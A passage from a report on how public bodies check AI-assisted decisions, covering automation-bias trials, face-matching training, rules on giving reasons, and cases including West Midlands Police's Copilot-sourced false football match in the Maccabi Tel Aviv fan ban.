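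In a reply to the trial, Zwaan and colleagues object that any wrong information would worsen diagnoses. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result will also diagnose less well, and nobody would call that automation bias. This is a good objection, and to answer it the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made a similar comparison by telling half their participants that consultants had written the scores.

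For a manager, the harm is the same whether people accept wrong information only from AI or from any source that is usually reliable, but the remedy may differ. In the second case, lessons about language models don't address the cause, and staff need time and records to check the facts. Zerilli reports in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, despite often rigorous training. Ben Green was slightly more hopeful, concluding that training reduces the bias without removing it.

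In a later trial, the same group gave physicians help at the moment of decision (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They recruited 72 physicians with AI training. ClinicalTrialsFinder lists the entry rules, which required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice. The physicians again had six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors in three.

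One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups had training, so this trial measures the effect of the signals, not of the training. It also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light probably had more effect, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't show which three are wrong. But a physician who follows the light has not become better at judging outputs. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green and the physician may check even less.

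### Checking the faces that software finds

Face comparison is much closer to police work, and researchers have tested both the staff who do it and the courses they take. When police search a database for a face from CCTV, the software typically returns a list of candidates, and a person must decide whether any of them matches.

Australia's passport office uses such lists to catch people applying under a false name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested its staff on real passport photos. Each list had eight faces. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant, and the rest showed only strangers whom the software had picked as the closest likenesses. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that nobody matched.

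The 24 passport officers who used this software in their daily work got 48.1% right, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. The officers checked an average of 60 lists a day at work, but longer-serving officers were no more accurate. An earlier study, *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), also found that accuracy was unrelated to experience or training.

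Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They have more training, spend more of their day on detailed comparisons and often work alongside experienced colleagues. They picked the wrong person less often than the officers, but were just as likely to miss the applicant's photo when it was there. Their advantage is therefore more useful to a police force trying not to stop innocent people than to an office trying to catch fraud.

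Seven people are a small sample, though Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, found an advantage for such specialists in a study that included 61 examiners and 39 professional teams. The harder problem is that nobody knows whether training made the examiners good, since people with a talent for faces may have chosen the job or stayed in it.

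Facial recognition software has improved since 2015, but this may not make it easier for operators to judge its outputs. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* notes that newer algorithms may return wrong candidates who look more like the person being searched for.

### Courses that trainees liked

*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 courses, most for police, border and passport staff, and tested four. Two one-hour online courses did not improve students' accuracy. A half-day course for 204 Australian government staff did not improve accuracy either, although 93% of those trainees believed they had improved.

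The fourth was a three-day course for a British police service. Its 32 trainees improved slightly on a standard test with clear photos. On images like those in their casework, such as a custody photo beside a blurred CCTV still, they scored 72% after the course, while a comparison group that had taken ineffective courses scored 71%.

All 11 courses included exercises with feedback, so error practice does not guarantee success, at least in the amount that a short course can offer. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) suspected that the courses failed because they told trainees to compare features without telling them which ones mattered. Earlier work had shown that specialist examiners got the most information from ears and from marks such as scars and moles, while novices focused more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

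The researchers put this into a set of slides that took about six minutes to read. Among people who read them, accuracy on clear photos rose from 81% to 86%. Other participants read slides that directed them to the mouth and face shape, and their accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. Even so, 86% of this second group thought the training had helped. A manager who judges a course by its feedback forms could easily keep one that makes staff less accurate.

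The benefit came from recognising when two photos showed different people, which an officer must do to reject a false match. The benefit was less clear when one photo was of poor quality. Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, later gave the same slides to 113 people and found no improvement in their accuracy. By one measure, another 107 people who took an unrelated course became worse at telling faces apart while the trained group held steady, so the slides may have prevented a decline. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* reports a gain with masked faces. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* found that a five-and-a-half-minute lesson helped with fingerprints, but a similar lesson did not help novices with faces.

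These results favour short, specific instructions on where to look, but a force should test such instructions on its own staff and images before relying on them. Choosing the right people may help more than training them. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues proposed selecting operators with a simulation of the actual task. *Selecting police super-recognisers* uses the passport candidate lists as one of its tests for finding officers with exceptional ability.

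### Few trials with police officers or caseworkers

Very few trials from 2025 and 2026 train police officers or caseworkers and then count the AI errors they catch. The closest trials either did not vary training or did not test working operators. *Better Together?* randomly varied whether child-protection teams saw a score, not how the county trained them. Gosciak and colleagues varied the quality of the advice that benefits caseworkers saw. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated the face-search system that Italian police use, but they tested 180 untrained students and other volunteers. They defended this choice partly by saying that most operators are not experts in face matching. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* likewise reports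 that many agencies do not require training for people who use facial recognition.

There is better evidence on training police judgement in general. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah) reports a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers. The course taught officers to consider different interpretations of a situation before settling on one. In later assessments, trained officers considered a wider range of evidence and thought of more explanations for what people were doing. An officer with a plausible facial recognition match needs the same habit, but the trial did not involve AI, and officers may not apply the habit when they review AI outputs.

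### What a training requirement could contain

A rule that operators must show they can do the checking expected of them is better justified than a rule that every operator must have a certain number of hours of training, which would be hard to defend with so little evidence.

Tool instruction can be short, but everyone needs it. A screener who doesn't know that the score predicts removal from home can't tell what would count as an error in it. AI literacy training should probably last an hour or two, long enough to explain that a confident answer can be wrong. The trials so far give no reason to expect a longer general course to make staff good at finding errors.

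Most of the training time should go to practice in finding errors, with instructions on where to look. For a risk score, this might mean checking whose record produced the score and whether a family with a known history appears to have none. For a generated summary, it might mean replaying the parts of an interview where people usually mention self-harm or violence. Course designers first need to know how the particular system fails, so a public body that keeps no record of its system's errors can't design this part of the course.

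The test at the end should use new cases, with the usual files and the usual time. It must include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, or staff could pass by rejecting everything. Even then, the result can mislead. Suppose that a test has 20 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, and that the real system is 95% accurate:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
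| Right outputs rejected | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in the test | 27 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Effect of overrides on 1,000 real cases | about 28 fewer correct decisions | 160 fewer correct decisions |

The test score has gone up, but the operator now does more damage at work, because correct outputs are far more common there than in the test. The examiner should therefore weight the two rates by the system's accuracy at work and the harm each kind of error does. Some operators may be less suspicious at work than in a test where half the outputs are wrong, which would reduce the damage but also make them miss more errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe how people miss more of the events they are looking for when those events are rare. Operators who do well in the test therefore still need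 continuing tests at work.

A test with only 20 errors is too short to rank individuals. Someone who catches 14 of them scores 70%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. The test can still identify people who catch almost nothing, and the combined results can show how well the office as a whole catches errors.

Public bodies could also use the same test to learn whether the course works. Few offices can train everyone at once, so a manager could randomly choose who trains first and test both groups before the second group starts. That would provide the untrained comparison group that the physician trials lacked, at little extra cost.

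The manager should decide in advance what happens to people who fail. They might practise more, work in pairs or move to tasks that don't involve checking the system. If nearly everyone fails after practice, the cause is more likely the system, the files or the time allowed than the operators. The public body shouldn't count its operators as a safeguard until it has fixed the problem.

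## Does having to give reasons make officials more careful?

A public body can also ask officials to explain their decisions at different points. In the case of the hungry six-year-old, the county could ask the caseworker to write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before seeing the score. It could ask for reasons only if the caseworker overrides the score, or also if the caseworker accepts it. Or it could require only a note in the file that software produced a score.

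Caseworkers who write a provisional decision have their own view to compare with the score. Requiring reasons makes it possible to check whether an override has any basis and whether anyone looked at the case before accepting the score. If the score is disclosed, the family or a judge knows there is something to ask about, but a caseworker can disclose a score without having thought about it.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

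Sterz and colleagues warned that requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier for officials to agree with the system than to override it. Many managers would be tempted to adopt this rule because overrides are less common than agreements and look riskier.

The earlier threshold for overriding, R/(L + R), counted only the harm from leaving a wrong output in place (L) and from overriding a right one (R). Suppose that an override also costs the official c, in effort and awkward questions. The official will then override only if the probability that the output is wrong exceeds

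(R + c)/(L + R).

If wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly overriding one each do 10 units of harm, and the effort of giving reasons for an override (c) counts as 2 units, the threshold for overriding rises from a 50% to a 60% chance that the recommendation is wrong. An official who thinks a recommendation is 55% likely to be wrong will now accept it. If accepting takes the same effort, the threshold returns to 50%.

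Supporters of narrow discretion might welcome the higher threshold, because an official who has to write down a reason may drop an override based on a vague feeling. Good overrides are also easier to justify than poor ones. An official can quickly write, for example, that a conviction belongs to the suspect's father. But the rule also gives officials who have not yet formed a view a reason not to look for errors, since finding one would create more work.

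### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case an official should consider next and for what action, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the immigration tools the government is using or trying out.

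Privacy International, a campaign group in London, spent a year obtaining documents about the tool under freedom of information law. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The group's later complaint to the data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), adds that this applies to every set of rules in the tool. Several sets, including the one for preparing removals, also give officials longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

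Privacy International calls both features "design nudges" towards accepting. The first clearly is one, but the second could encourage either accepting or rejecting. A long period for changing a rejection makes it easier to switch from rejecting to accepting than the reverse, but it might also encourage an undecided official to reject, since there is more time to undo it.

The explanation may also tell managers little. The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot, which Privacy International cites, refers to a list of rejection reasons. It found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often and recommended changing the list. An official who picks "not listed" does slightly more work than one who accepts the recommendation, but doesn't tell the manager what was wrong with it.

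The evaluation also found that officials accepted more recommendations than under the previous system. That fits the complaint about nudges, but officials would also accept more if the recommendations had improved. Written reasons for accepting would help distinguish these explanations, but the tool doesn't require them. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for people affected by the tool say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

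The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reports the Home Office's position that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The ICO agreed with this description, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not whether officials' reviews were meaningful. The extra step gives someone a chance to reconsider, but only a small one if the same official completes it a minute later.

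According to Privacy International, the training materials instruct officials to accept only appropriate recommendations and to check other Home Office databases, but don't specify which information to look for or how to weigh it. To detain someone lawfully, an official must weigh how long removal will take, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. A click on "accept" doesn't show that the official considered any of these.

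Managers can create a similar imbalance when they check decisions. A second Home Office tool helps officials review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International's reading of the training materials, checkers can send back a decision to move someone to the handheld tracker, but they only report the outcome and any feedback if the caseworker keeps the person on the ankle tag. A caseworker who wants to avoid redoing work therefore has a reason to leave the tag on.

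Between May and August 2023 the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews and ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of them. Privacy International takes this as evidence of poor human review. The low rate may reflect the form more than the quality of review, because the tool cannot recommend ending tracking and supplies no standard text for doing so.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Officials who disagree with a recommendation may also expect more blame if their decision turns out badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges decided by telephone, usually in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could mention whether a risk score rated the defendant low, moderate or high.

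From June 2011, a state law recommended release without cash bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The score stayed the same, so the law gave judges a recommendation but no new prediction. Lenient decisions for these defendants still rose by about half, although the law should have changed nothing if judges used recommendations only as information about risk.

Part of that rise came from the law also requiring judges to consider the score, which had previously been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off to the recommendation itself. As a check, Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge would hardly need a score to see that they were low-risk, yet their chance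 of a lenient decision rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but nobody measured blame. Judges may also have taken the new law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and felt they should respect it.

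Kentucky's judges had to justify overrides, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, so the effort of giving reasons explains little here. If a manager shortens an override form, officials may therefore override no more often, because they still expect to take the blame alone. Requiring reasons for accepting the software's output might help, though Albright's study didn't test this, because an official who has written down why the output was right can't later blame the software for the whole decision.

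Recommendations may have a similar effect in immigration work. Albright cites research by Hausman showing that the release rate at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

### Telling people that they are accountable

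Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people check a machine more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In a simulated flight task, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Many officials, however, answer for meeting a daily target for cases closed, which is quite different from being accountable for accuracy.

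The same group got a weaker result with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Professional pilots probably already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter's reminder adds little, and the same may be true of experienced caseworkers.

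A hiring experiment suggests that telling officials what might be wrong does more to make them careful than reminding them of their duty. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to select job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who knew about the errors checked more, but to the researchers' surprise, those told of their responsibility did not.

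Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and the study did not show that the group warned about errors chose better, although its members rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people that they are responsible is also different from making them explain themselves to somebody. Still, the result counts against relying on a statement in a policy or above a signature box that the official remains accountable.

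The effect may also depend on when officials learn that they must give reasons. An official who knows from the start can look harder at the case, while one who finds out afterwards can only look for a defence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to test accountability before the decision by repeating their Dutch experiment on selective adherence. They would make some participants accountable, chosen at random, and see whether those participants relied less on advice that matched a stereotype. The conference abstract gives the design without results, so the idea remains a plausible hypothesis.

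### Deciding before seeing the output

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs intended to make people think without asking them to justify anything. The task was about the nutritional content of meals. One design made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. The 199 participants included some who saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away and some who had no AI.

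Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with the simple explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. A benefits office that adopted such a design should expect complaints, and it should not assume that the staff who most need help will benefit most.

Newer research suggests that the order in which people see AI advice and form their own view matters for professionals as well. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Physicians' accuracy generally held steady when the tool was wrong. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, especially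 if it came with a written explanation.

The wording of the task may also influence whether people look at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how 208 people used an AI fact-checker when they could open the documents behind its answers. In early sessions, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit.

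That change came from only three sessions, but it is relevant to the Home Office's screen. An official has to open the file to say whether a person is fit to be detained, but can accept or reject a recommendation without opening it.

In the main experiment, participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed flawed. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people opened at least one of an AI answer's sources only 22–28% of the time. A list of sources beneath an AI-written summary is therefore not evidence that the official read any of them.

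Officials who decide before seeing the system's advice may defend their view even when the system is right, which would raise the wrongful override rate. This risk matters most where the system is very accurate or where officials already give too little weight to good advice, as the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. A public body should therefore measure both kinds of error before and after it has officials decide first.

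### Police reports that software drafts

American states have started regulating AI-generated text by requiring disclosure. Under California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, police reports written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which video or audio recordings the draft drew on.

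Utah's law is simpler. It requires a notice that the report contains AI-generated text, and the author must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy.

The disclosure mainly helps people outside the force. A defence lawyer who sees it can ask the officer which sentences came from the software. The signature adds a legal risk for the officer if the report is false, which may encourage checking. But the signature is the same for every report, and an officer can sign without rewatching the recording.

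The retained draft is probably the most valuable part. If a report says that a man "reached towards his waistband" but the video doesn't show it, a lawyer can use the draft to find out whether the software wrote that sentence and the officer missed the error, or the officer added it. A supervisor can also compare many drafts with the final reports, but needs the recordings to tell whether an officer who never changes anything is reading the drafts.

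Requiring officers to give a reason for accepting every sentence of a draft would be absurd. They could instead dictate a short account of the important events before opening the draft. This would apply the lesson about deciding first and preserve what they remembered, but it would also take some of the time the software was meant to save.

### A useless reason and a useful one

Suppose that software in a benefits office recommends suspending a man's payments because he may have undeclared earnings. The officer agrees, and could record the decision like this:

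> Case reviewed and all relevant information considered. The system has identified a high risk of undeclared earnings. I agree with its recommendation.

Or like this:

> The flag is based on six payments of £240 from Marsh Roofing, January to June. He told me on 3 July that the firm was repaying a loan, but he has no record of lending it money. A payslip he sent us in March for another claim shows two days' work that month at £120 a day. The National Insurance number on it is his. I have not contacted the firm. A bank record of the loan would change my mind.

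Both notes reach the same decision. The first could apply to any file, and the officer could have written it without noticing that the payments went into another man's account. The second contains facts that a colleague can check, including one that the software did not supply. It also gives the claimant's explanation and what could prove him right, so he or an adviser would know what to look for in an appeal. Where English law requires reasons, the second note is much closer to what a court would accept.

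The officer could still be wrong, since one payslip doesn't show that the man worked in the other five months. But a careful reader can see that gap because the officer wrote down what the decision was based on.

### Time, stock phrases and reasons written by AI

The second note might take three minutes longer than the first. In Allegheny County, which makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, three extra minutes each would add up to about four hours of staff time daily. If the county hired nobody, caseworkers would probably spend less time reading files and calling people back, and their decisions would get worse even though their notes were fuller.

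A public body could ask for full reasons in only some cases, chosen at random. If officials know in advance which cases these are, they may be careful only with those. Telling them afterwards gives them a reason to be careful with every case, but they will have to reconstruct their thinking from memory. One compromise is to ask in every case for a single fact that supports the decision and doesn't come from the software, and to require full reasons only for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

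Officials under pressure will also use stock phrases to satisfy the form, such as "flight risk" or "not listed", and drop-down menus encourage this. Sometimes the public body supplies the phrase. According to Privacy International, the Home Office's tagging tool generates text for the review form stating that the tool has already considered whether tracking is proportionate. An official who leaves that text in place puts their name to an assessment they may never have made.

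Language models make this problem harder to spot. An official can give a chatbot the file and the recommendation and ask it to justify the decision, and the justification will look more like the second note than the first. The Derbyshire investigation into chatbot-written charging paperwork shows that police already have to consider this possibility. If a rule rewards detailed reasons, officials could supply them without having checked anything.

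A supervisor who has read only the officer's note explaining a decision may not notice a mistake in it. In the skin diagnosis study that Columbia DBMI describes, written explanations raised the accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Supervisors know more about benefits than the public knows about skin, but if they haven't opened the file, they also have to rely mostly on the explanation. They can check one fact from the note, such as a March payslip, against the records. They can also ask the officer to explain the case without the note.

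## Cases in which managers failed to question an output

On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group a written report that cited a football match that never took place. Someone in the force had found the match through Microsoft Copilot. The most senior level of the force approved the report with the match still in it.

A supervisor who reads only a colleague's account of a case can easily miss an error like this. Inquiries and lawsuits have documented the Birmingham case and two older ones, at the Dutch tax authority and Detroit's police department, in enough detail to show who else might have caught the errors.

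### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans

The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group, made up of the council, the police and others, had to advise whether the visiting fans should get tickets. On 14 January 2026, the head of the police inspectorate reported to the Home Secretary on how the police force had made its case (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*).

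The force at first wanted to let the fans attend, but changed its mind after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands officer who took part turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away. Cooke therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told him.

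The "silver" commander, who drew up the operational plan, briefed the advisory group in person on 7 October. Cooke found one discrepancy in what the group heard that day, but nothing materially wrong with the commander's own briefing. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale. The "gold" commander, who was in overall charge, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

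The group advised on 16 October that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing, and the silver commander produced the longer report for a meeting on 24 October. These are the eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in it:

| What the police report claimed | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest UK match was against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
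| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
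| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mention one alleged assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The advice to exclude the fans came eight days before the report with the invented match, but the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says that this report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That makes sense only if the decision includes the group's choice on 24 October to keep the ban, because the police had not yet mentioned the match when the group met on 16 October. The false claims about Amsterdam are more important, since some were already in the letter of 10 October. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the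 ban.

### How much of it came from Copilot

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. One interviewee called the match "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model makes up. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but did not say how many.

People probably made some of the mistakes without help from software. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about an Israeli match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure a "professional assumption".

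Checking would not have taken long. A list of past fixtures would have exposed the invented match. For at least three of the other seven errors, the force already had a document that contradicted its report. Its own records put the Dutch deployment at about 2,000, and the Dutch reports its officers had assessed gave the true accounts of the canal and the injured officer.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment, though he found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans more to blame. This looks like selective adherence, because an AI answer that fitted what commanders already believed went unchallenged. But the force was equally uncritical of claims that don't seem to have come from AI, and a rule covering only AI would not have removed those claims.

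### Who could have checked the report

The force had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report. He doesn't specify whether the West Ham match was part of that material.

The advisory group did question the police, but its questions made things worse. Both documents with false claims were replies to a request for more justification. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, which gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence". Someone who has already made a recommendation will usually respond to such a request by looking for more support. The group would have learned more by asking where one particular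 claim came from.

Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who holds the chief constable to account, told MPs on 1 December that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although he was still making inquiries. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account.

MPs also asked Guildford that day about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He told the inspectorate the same. On 12 January he wrote to the MPs to say that the source was Copilot, and apologised.

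In her Commons statement (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026), the Home Secretary counted the chief's evidence among the force's misleading communications. The Home Affairs Committee later concluded that he had not misled it intentionally. The use of Copilot seems to have been unauthorised, and staff did not initially tell him or his assistant chief constable about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, five weeks after MPs first asked. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

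A chief constable can't check every sentence a large force writes, and Guildford relied on advice. After 1 December, though, he had to answer a specific question about one sentence. He could probably have settled it by asking whoever wrote the sentence to repeat the search in front of him.

No manager had decided that Copilot was suitable for this work either. In Jacques (2026), *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the lawyer James Arrowsmith points out that AI gets into workplaces through search engines and browser plug-ins, often without oversight or training. Most of the rules on decision support are written for public bodies that know they are using a system, but the senior officers in this case apparently didn't know that their force was using one.

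### Allegations and changes since January

Guildford retired within days of the inspectorate's letter. On 26 August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. It is investigating Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

These are allegations, and the notices don't mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer, who played a lead role in compiling the report, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. Guildford may not have scrutinised such an influential document enough. The investigation covers the force's leadership as well as the staff member, so it does not so far fit the pattern of a moral crumple zone.

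The acting chief constable, Scott Green, had Copilot turned off across the force until the force had guidelines and better oversight, according to The JC, a Jewish newspaper. The "bespoke training" he announced for all staff was about antisemitism. Switching Copilot off removes one source of false statements, but officers can still find AI-written answers through a search engine, and it does not require commanders to use the intelligence unit.

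The force's internal auditors found related weaknesses elsewhere. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) gave the force's information governance the lowest of four ratings and described weak quality reviews by managers as a continuing theme. Poor record keeping was a common cause of problems across the audits. But Joyce concluded that the force's controls were "generally operating effectively". Joyce did no audit work on the Maccabi case.

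The inspectorate's final report came out by early September. It called for a government review and made 36 further recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The report said chief constables should put robust quality checks around any intelligence or risk assessment that AI helped to produce, and the College of Policing should update its intelligence guidance to cover AI. It also said new guidance for safety advisory groups should require members to declare their use of AI and treat its output as always needing human verification.

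The duty to declare AI use might have prevented the chief's false denials if the staff member had complied. Human verification is a weaker safeguard unless the guidance specifies who checks what, and against which source. Several people handled the West Midlands report, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked it.

### Two investigations in Derbyshire

Derbyshire Constabulary, unlike West Midlands, had approved Copilot and set conditions for its use. From May 2025, officers were allowed to use it for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but not to enter operational, sensitive or personal data.

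TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that a senior detective allegedly used Microsoft Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and allegedly entered sensitive case information into it. The detective's force referred the matter to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) on 23 June 2026 after an internal review. The IOPC is examining the detective's use of Copilot from May 2025 to June 2026 and has made no finding.

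The force is also conducting a criminal investigation into whether an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in June that the officer had been removed from frontline duties but nobody had been arrested. Prosecutors were contacting defence teams about cases that might be affected. A short web summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, states that the two investigations concern different officers.

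If the allegations against the detective are true, a written condition failed to prevent misuse, possibly for a year. The force deserves credit for its internal review, since many organisations would not have looked. No public information so far shows whether a supervisor read the detective's decisions during that time, or whether anything in them looked odd.

### Flagged families in the Netherlands

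From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score working parents' applications for childcare benefit for the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

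An official in that position had a reason to look for something wrong but could not judge whether the flag was justified or whether citizenship had raised the family's score. The model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a factor, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. A caseworker who read a family's whole file could have found that the family had done nothing wrong, but could not have discovered the discrimination by reading files one at a time.

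The tax authority read the childcare benefit law so strictly that parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare bill, or to prove that they had paid it, could be required to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

Much of the harm also had nothing to do with the model. A separate fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of families because they had used the same childminding agency. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one such case and should compensate the parents. That summer the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same case. Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

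The officials who reviewed flagged applications knew too little to challenge the model, while managers received a clear warning about the fraud team and did not respond to it. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and it opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022. A register can alert journalists and lawyers to a model, but it would not by itself have shown the caseworker why the model had flagged a family.

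### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

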